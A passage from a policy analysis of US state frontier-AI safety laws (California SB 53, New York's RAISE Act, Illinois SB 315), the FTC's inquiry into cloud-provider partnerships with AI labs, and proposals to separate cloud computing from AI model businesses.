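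The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the successor bill, *SB 53* (2025), describes SB 1047's proposed requirements. Before training a model, a developer would have needed safeguards against theft, the ability to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model.

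SB 1047 let developers assess their own models and proceed without a license, but its penalties were large. A developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, could owe up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model exactly at the bill's threshold, those maximums would be about $17 million and $52 million.

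The bill would have required companies that rent out computing power to check whether a customer intended to train a covered model, with penalties starting at $50,000. This provision is awkward for the anti-monopoly school because Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have questioned AI start-ups about their training plans while selling competing products. Khan described the same conflict of interest in Amazon's marketplace.

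Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object that it would entrench large companies.

### Three state laws and a $500 million revenue test

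Wiener's second bill, SB 53, kept the compute threshold but replaced the ban on dangerous releases with a duty to publish. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that has passed 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a cloud provider's revenue counts if it controls the lab, but normally not if it only holds a minority stake.

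A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, which the law defines in almost the same terms as the 2026 federal draft. The framework must also cover model theft and the company's internal use of its models. When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

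A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has far fewer obligations. Its report on a new model needs little more than a release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must still report serious incidents and may not punish safety staff for raising concerns with the authorities, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

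New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in 2025 with tougher terms. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, just over a week after Trump issued an order against state AI laws, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). In March 2026 she signed an amendment that brought the act closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based size test with the $500 million revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

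Illinois adopted the same threshold and revenue test in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law's main addition is a yearly independent audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

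| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for full duties | 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
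| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework duty starts in 2028 |

All three laws require faster notice, within 24 hours, of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to register, which resembles licensing, but does not make them wait for approval of a model. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement listing names, addresses, owners and contacts, and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company with $500 million in revenue could pay without much trouble. The Paypers reported that New York had opened registration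 by November 2026.

The ownership section of that filing has some value to an antitrust enforcer. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the previous five years, so it would have to disclose a large investment by a cloud provider. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more.

The revenue test removes most of the cost problem for small developers, but developers still influence the rules because each one writes the framework that the law then holds it to. Each law also requires the framework to explain how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the leading labs have the most say in what those are. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company has met the framework requirements, not whether its models are safe, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass.

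### Who lobbied for and against them

Most of the leading labs fought SB 1047, though they should have welcomed it if compute thresholds protect them. The AI Now Institute describes large parts of the technology industry as pushing against the bill "with all their might", even though it covered a very narrow class of models. OpenAI, despite Altman's testimony the year before, warned that the bill might slow progress. Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator also campaigned against it. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom that they feared for California's innovation economy. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company was not certain.

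In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* lists three campaign groups as sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. Economic Security California Action is aligned with the anti-monopoly movement and made an anti-monopoly case for the bill. In the group's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), its director, Teri Olle, urged Newsom to sign so that a handful of Big Tech chief executives and their investors could not decide what was safe for everyone else. She also praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

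Olle reverses the capture claim by arguing that leaving safety to the companies is itself a concentration of power, which a public rule reduces. The group is hard to dismiss as a front for the labs because in 2026 it sponsored a bill to stop the very largest platforms from favouring their own products. According to the California Legislature's *SB 1074*, Google opposed that bill and Y Combinator was the other sponsor. The two sponsors had been on opposite sides of SB 1047, so their shared dislike of dominant platforms did not determine their views on safety rules.

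Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, with Encode Justice and another campaign group, the Secure AI Project. Supporters included unions, AI safety organisations, Tech Oversight's California branch and Anthropic, whose letter is the best evidence for a mild version of the capture argument. The company wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and praised it for avoiding the prescriptive technical mandates of the year before. Senator Scott Wiener's office likewise described SB 53 as turning the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Companies that already followed these practices would have to change little to comply. However, Anthropic also endorsed the exemption for smaller companies, which suggests that it was not trying to burden them. It also argued that without a law, competition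 could push labs to cut back their safety programmes.

Trade associations took a position closer to what capture theory predicts. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. They objected to the size test and wanted the law to focus on a model's risk instead, arguing that small companies, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can also build dangerous models. Applying the rules to small firms would have raised costs for their members' rivals. But the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto had warned against thresholds based on company size for the same reason, so the argument also had support from people without that interest. The associations also wanted looser deadlines and lower penalties, which suggests that they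 cared at least as much about reducing their own members' burdens as about raising rivals' costs.

The changes to SB 53 show more clearly what the opposition achieved. According to the Assembly committee, legislators addressed the opposition's concerns by dropping independent audits planned for 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold helped mid-sized developers, while the lower penalties helped the largest ones. Companies can capture regulation by weakening a rule, as well as by using it to keep others out. The remedy for this kind of capture is a stronger rule, so it does not support the case for having no rule.

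By 2026 the leading labs had become more willing to accept outside checks. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's bill, including its audit requirement, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, while trade groups warned about liability, standards and effects on open-source work. The labs may have come to want oversight, or they may have preferred a law they could already largely satisfy to something like SB 1047. Their support fits both explanations equally well.

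A safety law could favour developers much more directly by limiting their liability. As introduced in February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill from SB 315, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The AI Now Institute criticised a similar California proposal, SB 813, because it would let companies use a safety certification as a shield in court. The three state laws in the table offer no such immunity, though those of New York and Illinois expressly create no new right for private citizens to sue.

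Economic Security California Action does not speak for Lina Khan or the Open Markets Institute. Khan's 2023 essay appeared almost six months before Biden's order, so it cannot be read as a judgment on thresholds. The Open Markets Institute's reluctance to create new agencies is more consistent with SB 53, which sends reports to an existing emergency office, than with SB 1047, which proposed a new board. The AI Now Institute, an ally of the Neo-Brandeisian school, favored regulation in the fight over SB 1047 but complained that concern about existential risk had drawn attention away from harms that companies were already causing.

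### Ageing thresholds, late entrants and open weights

A fixed threshold goes out of date as developers use more computing and computing gets cheaper. Anderljung and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. At that rate, the successor to a model trained with one-fifth of the threshold would exceed it in a little over a year. If the price of an operation halved every two years, the $174 million run would cost about $43 million after four years and $22 million after six, by which time a rule meant for the largest companies would cover much smaller ones. The revenue test now protects those smaller companies from the full duties, but it is not indexed to inflation, so it will gradually protect fewer of them.

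The second problem is that dangerous models may fall below the threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. The revenue test makes this worse. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales could train one of the most capable models in the world and have to give California little more than a basic report and notice of serious incidents. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators accept that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

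The usual reply is that governments can update the test. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, but lets regulators consider other criteria, such as a model's performance or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert them to models that the numerical criteria don't cover. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. SB 1047 would have let its board adopt such changes. This choice is a dilemma for anyone worried about regulatory capture, because companies have reason to lobby an agency that can change the threshold quickly, but a legislature may leave an obsolete threshold in place for years.

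Late entrants have a related complaint, which is that incumbents grew large before these laws existed, while a newcomer will face them as it grows. The laws reduce this disadvantage because they don't exempt firms already in the market, whose frameworks must also cover their frontier models in general. Still, a developer that crosses the $500 million threshold suddenly needs a framework, regular risk summaries and, in Illinois, an auditor within 90 days if it qualifies after the start of 2028. Some of that work is substantial, but a company that has paid for a training run above 10^26 operations is unlikely to be deterred by it.

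The objection about open weights is more serious for the anti-monopoly school, since freely available models give start-ups an alternative to buying from the leading labs. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model. Meta and other opponents of SB 1047 feared that developers would be held responsible for what others did with the models they released. A company that sells access through its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but one that has published the weights cannot. A ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk would therefore burden open developers more, even though its wording applied to everyone.

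Anderljung and colleagues reply that open models deserve closer scrutiny for exactly this reason. They cite a study that removed the safety filters from one of Meta's models using less than $200 of technical resources. They still consider the open release of less capable models an important public good, and want restraint only for frontier models.

The laws that passed mostly avoid the conflict. SB 53 treats publishing a model's weights as one way of deploying it, with the same reporting duties as selling access, and forbids neither. Trade groups still wanted the law to state that a developer's obligations end when an unaffiliated company substantially modifies its model. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a start-up that lightly adapts a downloaded model seems to fall outside the definition.

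Unlike the final act, the New York State Senate's earlier text of the RAISE Act also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. This would have kept developers from using distillation to avoid the compute threshold, but it would also have covered companies whose own training runs had never come near 10^26 operations.

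## The FTC inquiry into cloud providers' deals with AI labs

The safety laws of California, New York and Illinois impose duties on the company that trains a model. They require little of the cloud providers that finance that company, rent it computing power and sell its models, often while developing rival models of their own. The anti-monopoly school wants governments to examine those ties first. The earliest detailed evidence about them came from an FTC inquiry that ran under Lina Khan from 2023 to January 2025. The inquiry focused on competition and barely covered accidents or misuse, and the FTC ended it without accusing any company of breaking the law.

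### From a staff paper to compulsory orders

In June 2023, FTC staff published *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*, which made the same argument about essential inputs as Khan's essay from the month before. Khan had named computing and data, and the staff added skilled engineers. They also warned of tying, in which a company sells one product only to customers who buy another, and of incumbents buying young rivals instead of competing with them.

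The paper acknowledged a counterexample in freely available image generators, which had quickly overtaken the proprietary ones that inspired them. Some users had also removed the safeguards and made intimate images of people without their consent. This is one of the few points where the inquiry touched on misuse.

Merger control was poorly suited to these deals. American law requires companies to notify the government before certain large acquisitions, but many transactions fall outside the requirement. In 2021 the FTC counted 616 such transactions by the five biggest technology companies over about a decade. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon each hired leading staff from an AI start-up and licensed its technology without buying the company.

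On 25 January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to supply information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers for a market study without accusing anyone of an offence. The commissioners voted 3–0, and the companies had 45 days to respond. Khan wanted to know whether the ties let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access" (Fortune, 2024). The FTC asked for the contracts, the reasons for them, any internal analysis of their effect on competition, and details of how far each cloud provider influenced its partner's decisions, including those about releasing new products.

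Six months later Khan and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department issued a statement with the heads of competition enforcement in the European Union and Britain. In *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024), they warned that a few companies might control the essential inputs, that existing digital giants might extend their power into AI, and that partnerships might help those giants neutralise challengers. They accepted that some partnerships may do no harm.

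The four officials favoured fair dealing, a choice of suppliers, and interoperability, meaning that one company's products work with another's. They promised to scrutinise closely any claim that interoperability would compromise privacy or security. A dominant firm can use security as an excuse to shut out rivals, but a lab may have sound reasons to restrict access to a dangerous model. Competition officials would need technical help to tell the two apart. The statement created no new rules, and each authority kept its own powers and made its own decisions.

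### What the staff examined

The FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), appeared on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump's inauguration. It is based on documents that the five companies had submitted by September 2024 and public information up to January 2025. It contains no legal conclusions or formal economic analysis. Staff did not use the orders to question rival labs, smaller cloud companies or customers, who might have described the partnerships differently.

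Confidentiality also limited the report, because the staff had to combine or anonymise much of what they learned. Many findings therefore refer to "at least one" provider or partnership, and readers often cannot tell whether a troubling term appears in one contract or all three.

According to press reports and company announcements, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic, for a total of $24.3 billion. Training costs help explain these sums. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected that to reach $5 billion or $10 billion within two years.

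### What the cloud providers received

The providers gained a financial interest in the labs' success. Microsoft had a right to OpenAI's profits up to a reported cap of $92 billion, and Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. The internal documents confirmed press reports of agreements to share the labs' revenue. Some of the documents also discussed the possibility of a provider buying its partner outright.

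The cloud providers' influence over the labs varied. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one provider had a right to advance notice of important decisions. These rights can matter even if an investor has no vote, because a lab has reason to listen to a company that supplies its money and computers.

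At least one lab's contract required it to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it offered through its own service. FTC staff read this to mean that the lab could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud. They treated this as a restriction on competition because the lab could not win customers by offering a better model directly. The term could also hinder a cautious release if a lab wanted to try a new model on its own servers first and watch for misuse. The state safety laws would do little about such a term, since a minority investor can press for an early launch without taking on the lab's duties.

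The providers also learned a lot about their partners' technology. Several had access to models, training methods or other intellectual property, and in at least one partnership, employees of one company worked at the other. One provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive. Another planned to train its models on its partner's output. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing and data to continue the work.

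The providers also received business information from the labs. One received weekly revenue trends from its partner. Another said the relationship gave it a "multi-year crystal ball" into the computing that advanced AI would need, which would help it decide what chips and data centres to build.

In return, the labs received cash, engineering support, access to the providers' business customers, and discounts on computing, some much larger than those the providers advertised. Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. The study did not cover the discounts that other large customers negotiated privately, so FTC staff could not say how the labs' discounts compared.

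### How circular spending works

The partnerships also required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the FTC staff called circular spending. According to press reports, Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon over five years and at least $3 billion with Google, which was more than Google had invested. OpenAI committed to spend billions with Microsoft, but the exact amount was not public.

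Suppose a cloud provider invests $4 billion in a lab, and the lab promises to spend $4 billion on the provider's services over five years. The provider spends 60 cents to supply each dollar of services. These figures are illustrative and ignore interest, taxes and discounts.

| Step | Provider's cash | Lab's cash |
|---|---|---|
| Provider buys shares in the lab | −$4 billion | +$4 billion |
| Lab pays its cloud bills | +$4 billion | −$4 billion |
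| Provider pays for chips, power and staff | −$2.4 billion | None |
| Net change in cash | −$2.4 billion | $0 |
| What each has gained | Shares bought for $4 billion | $4 billion of computing |

The provider has spent a net $2.4 billion on shares that would have cost an investment fund $4 billion, so it can offer the lab better terms than the fund can. It also reports $4 billion in cloud sales that its own investment paid for. The lab receives real computing that it would have needed to buy from somebody, but an outsider who treats those sales as independent demand will overestimate how well the business is doing.

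The arrangement also limits the provider's losses. If the lab collapsed after two years, it would have paid the provider $1.6 billion for services that cost $960 million to supply. That $640 million margin would reduce the provider's loss to $3.36 billion, compared with $4 billion for the fund. One provider noted in an internal document that it could also resell the equipment or use it itself.

The advantage shrinks when computing capacity is scarce. If other customers would have paid full price for the same chips, serving the lab costs the provider $4 billion in lost sales, and the shares are no longer cheap. Microsoft and Amazon both told investors in 2024 that they had less AI capacity than customers wanted. Cheap shares may therefore explain less of the providers' interest than the example suggests, and other benefits, such as a large long-term customer and early knowledge of its technology,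 may explain more.

At least one company said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate deals, which different teams had negotiated. But the documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One provider's list of strategic reasons for its partnership began with the chance to win a large cloud commitment.

### The competition concerns and the partial dissent

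FTC staff identified three areas to watch. They worried first that a provider with a stake in one lab would have a reason to limit other labs' access to computing or raise their costs. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Another internal document described a few large customers with steep discounts as hoarding scarce chips. These documents are good evidence of a shortage but weaker evidence of favouritism, since a provider with no stake in any lab would also have had customers waiting. The staff had similar questions about engineers with rare skills, since a few companies might employ most of them.

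Another concern was that the deals could make it harder for labs to switch cloud providers. A lab that has promised billions to one provider has less to spend elsewhere. Amazon and Google also rent out their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a lab that builds its software around those chips has to rewrite some of it to leave. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and public changes to its code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.

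Finally, a provider could use what it learned from a lab to compete with that lab. The concern extended to labs outside the partnerships, because all three providers run marketplaces where customers can choose among many companies' models. A marketplace's owner can see which models sell and build similar ones. Khan had described the same conflict of interest at Amazon.

Khan described these risks more firmly than the staff did. In the FTC press release, she said the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in", deprive start-ups of essential inputs and expose sensitive information. The staff wrote mostly about what the partnerships "could" or "might" do and left their actual effect on competition to a later analysis.

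The commissioners voted 5–0 to publish the report, but the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the part on areas to watch. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even the partnerships themselves. He advised readers to skip that part or treat it with "tremendous skepticism".

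Ferguson thought the partnerships could do harm. He believed AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the largest technology companies, and he wanted the FTC to make sure those companies did not control AI developers to weaken that challenge. He also feared that hasty regulation would stifle the technology or drive it abroad. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) agreed with him and suggested also studying whether contracts between these companies might restrict what consumers can say or see.

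Their criticism of the predictions is fair, because the staff had heard only from the partners, and nobody can measure harm to rivals without asking them. But the criticism doesn't apply to the contract terms, which both commissioners thought the public should know about. The dispute was about how much evidence the FTC needs before it warns of a danger, and it resembles the older one between Khan and her critics over when to intervene.

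### What had changed by late 2026

Exclusivity, the most obvious form of lock-in, has largely ended. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, its cloud became the only one OpenAI could use. OpenAI's needs later outgrew what Microsoft could supply, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, and OpenAI joined Oracle and SoftBank in Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project. Microsoft and OpenAI restructured their deal in October 2025 after nearly a year of difficult negotiations. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) explains that a further agreement in April 2026 lets OpenAI work with other cloud providers but requires it to keep paying Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap.

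Anthropic also added suppliers, and now buys computing from all three of the largest cloud providers. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in the company, which had committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*. The deal is circular spending again, on a larger scale, but having several suppliers gives Anthropic an alternative if one treats it badly.

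| Partnership | In the January 2025 report | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion invested; Microsoft named as exclusive cloud provider | Stake of about 24%; OpenAI may use other clouds |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion invested; non-voting shares | Stake of 14.7%, non-voting, plus convertible notes |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion invested; non-voting shares | Stake of 13.7%, non-voting |

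As exclusivity faded, the spending commitments grew much larger. OpenAI promised Microsoft an additional $250 billion in the October 2025 deal. Anthropic's long-term commitments for computing exceeded $417 billion by early 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A lab with contracts like these can spread its work among several providers, but it cannot easily buy less computing. If it slowed down for safety reasons, it would still have to pay many of the bills.

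The FTC staff's description of investment money returning to the investor no longer fits Microsoft and OpenAI very well. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop 2026) reports another $10 billion in the following three months, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Together, these sums are about two and a half times the $13.75 billion that Microsoft had invested by January 2025, so much of the money must have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors. Microsoft has not disclosed how much of the $10 billion was for cloud services and how much was its share of OpenAI's revenue.

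Cloud providers and AI labs also depend on each other. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, describes an analysis that attributes about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. A supplier that relies so heavily on one customer has a strong reason to keep that customer happy and to want it to keep growing.

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 tested another of the staff's assumptions, that labs have few sources of money apart from cloud providers. The offering raised about $81 billion at $83 a share, the Associated Press reported, and made it easier for Anthropic to raise money from investors who don't sell computing. But the proceeds equal only about a fifth of what the company has committed to spend on computing. Seven technology companies, including Google, also agreed to buy a combined $26 billion of shares in a private sale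 alongside the offering.

Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of Anthropic after its IPO, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Neither stake carries votes, and the founders keep control through a separate class of shares. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into more shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8%, but Amazon chose not to waive an ownership cap that kept its stake lower at the time of the offering.

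Voting rights are therefore a poor measure of the relationship. In 2025 Anthropic made 47% of its sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms and, by Reuters' calculation, paid them about 16 cents for each dollar sold. The platforms can also see information about its pricing. In its prospectus, Anthropic described the partnerships as a fast way to reach customers, but warned investors that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing. Anthropic benefits from the deals, yet its warning matches two of the FTC staff's concerns. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show that any provider has mistreated Anthropic.

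A lab's bargaining position matters more when computing takes up a large share of its budget. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 55% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

### What enforcers did next

The FTC has not sued over any of the three partnerships, but it has been investigating Microsoft. According to Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024), it opened a broad inquiry in November 2024 after more than a year of informal interviews with competitors and business partners. Most of its questions concerned software licences that rivals say make it costly to run Microsoft products on other clouds. Fortune (2025) reported that about a third concerned AI. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *FTC Expands Microsoft Antitrust Investigation Under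 Trump Administration* (2025), officials were also asking whether Microsoft had arranged its OpenAI investment to avoid a merger review.

Officials also wanted to know whether Microsoft had cancelled AI projects of its own after investing in OpenAI. If it had, the harm would be more concrete than most of those in the staff report, because a potential competitor would have disappeared. There is a hint of the same thing in the 6(b) documents, where executives at a provider the staff did not name agreed that it made little sense to spend on their own models as well as their partner's.

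Ferguson became FTC chairman in January 2025 and continued the Microsoft investigation. In early 2026 the agency demanded information from at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). Kim (2026) reports in *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook* that by July the agency was examining whether licence terms and the AI features in Microsoft 365 locked customers in. A case on those grounds could succeed without addressing the OpenAI partnership.

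A second FTC investigation looks similar, but Deutscher (2026), in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*, reports that it concerns possible risks to consumers. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that the agency was preparing to demand information from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

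Britain's Competition and Markets Authority went further than the FTC by examining the deals under merger law. It opened cases on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and on Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, and closed all three in 2024. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation.

Most of those decisions were made on jurisdictional grounds, though they are often cited as proof that the partnerships are harmless. The authority concluded that Google had not acquired enough influence over Anthropic to count as a merger, that Anthropic's British business was too small for the Amazon deal to qualify, and that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. It accepted that a merger had taken place only in the Inflection case, where it assessed the effect on competition and found no serious problem. The other three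 decisions support the school's complaint that merger law fits these arrangements badly. By June 2026 the authority was using a newer power to investigate whether Microsoft should have "strategic market status", which would let the authority impose rules of conduct on the company. *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) reports that AI was among the subjects respondents raised.

### Whether AI markets are concentrated

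Free-market critics think the inquiry started from a mistaken premise. In comments to Japan's competition authority, the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE, 2024) questioned the fear that large technology companies would deny rivals chips, data and talent, and wanted enforcers to rely on evidence and established precedent. The law professor Jonathan Barnett has likewise opposed early antitrust intervention in generative AI, arguing that new firms keep entering the market. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* challenges the FTC's argument that incumbents' data gives them an advantage nobody else can match.

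Anthropic's growth is the best evidence for these critics. The company started in 2021 with no search engine, social network or shop to supply it with data. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Two of the giants that were expected to suppress newcomers helped fund Anthropic. FTC staff accepted that a partnership can be better for competition than a merger, and without the partnerships Anthropic might have grown more slowly or sold itself to one of its backers.

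The same history also supports the anti-monopoly side. The most successful newcomer needed money and computing power from competitors, which now own more than a quarter of it. One company in the FTC study believed that only a few developers could surpass the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud providers were an important way for them to get enough computing power. If that is right, a new lab would usually need the consent of a company already in the market to enter it.

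Much of the disagreement disappears when AI models and cloud computing are treated as separate markets. The market for models is highly competitive, and most of the critics' evidence comes from it. Cloud computing is far more concentrated, with three companies holding 61% of the market. Competition among models can continue for a long time despite that concentration, provided that the cloud companies sell to everyone on reasonable terms.

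The 6(b) study was least able to establish whether cloud providers favour the AI labs they partly own. The FTC sent its orders only to the partners, but labs with no cloud provider among their shareholders have the most relevant evidence. The prices, waiting times and contract terms they are given would show whether providers treat them worse. Without this evidence, the study gives governments good reason to monitor the partnerships, but a weaker basis for forcing the companies apart.

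## The proposal to separate cloud computing from AI models

The FTC never questioned labs that cloud providers do not own, so it could not establish whether the providers mistreat them. Narechania and Sitaraman would act without waiting to find out. Their leading proposal would bar companies that rent out computing from also owning businesses in the layers above it, which are models and applications. A cloud provider would then resemble an electricity company, which supplies factories but doesn't compete with them.

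The rule would cover every provider, including those that had broken no law. The case for such a severe remedy depends largely on showing that ordinary antitrust suits would not work.

### Why they expect antitrust suits to fail

Predatory pricing means selling below cost until a rival gives up, then raising prices. A cloud provider could do this to a newcomer, and the reward would be large because customers find it hard to switch providers. But the Supreme Court wrote in *Matsushita* (1986) that such schemes are rare and seldom succeed. Since *Brooke Group* (1993), a plaintiff has also had to show that the defendant could probably recover its losses. Narechania and Sitaraman fear that by the time anyone wins such a case, the damage will be permanent.

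A price squeeze is subtler. Suppose a provider spends $60 on computing to answer a batch of questions, and charges outside labs $100 for the same computing. Every lab, including the provider's own, has another $20 of costs a batch. If the provider sells its AI service for $90, it earns $10 a batch, while an outside lab that matches the price loses $30.

In *linkLine* (2009), internet companies that leased lines from AT&T complained of a similar squeeze. The Supreme Court ruled that AT&T had no duty to sell them wholesale access, so it did not have to leave them room for a profit. The lab in the example could not claim predatory pricing either, because $90 is more than the provider's own cost of $80.

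A Chicago School economist would doubt that the provider wants to squeeze outside labs. The provider earns $40 a batch when an outside lab buys the computing and only $10 when it serves the customer itself, so driving the lab out costs it $30 a batch. This is a good reason to think squeezes are uncommon, but it is weaker if the provider expects to raise prices later, or if investors reward growth over profit, as Khan argued they did at Amazon.

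Under the essential facilities doctrine, a monopolist that controls something its competitors need and cannot practically duplicate may have to share it. Narechania and Sitaraman think cloud infrastructure could qualify, since few businesses can afford to build their own. But in *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court warned that forced sharing may discourage investment, and it neither accepted nor rejected the doctrine. A plaintiff would also have difficulty because the cloud has three large sellers, so a start-up that Amazon turns away can try Microsoft.

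Antitrust cases are also slow. *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (von Thun and Hanley, 2024) points out that the European Commission took seven years to decide its case against Google's shopping service, and the appeals lasted another seven. An agency must sue each company separately, and a mistreated lab may not dare to sue a supplier it still needs.

Narechania and Sitaraman conclude that governments should keep enforcing antitrust law but also make rules in advance. They acknowledge that such rules can cause problems, such as new barriers to entry, but think the risk is worth taking in markets like this one.

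### The rules they would use instead

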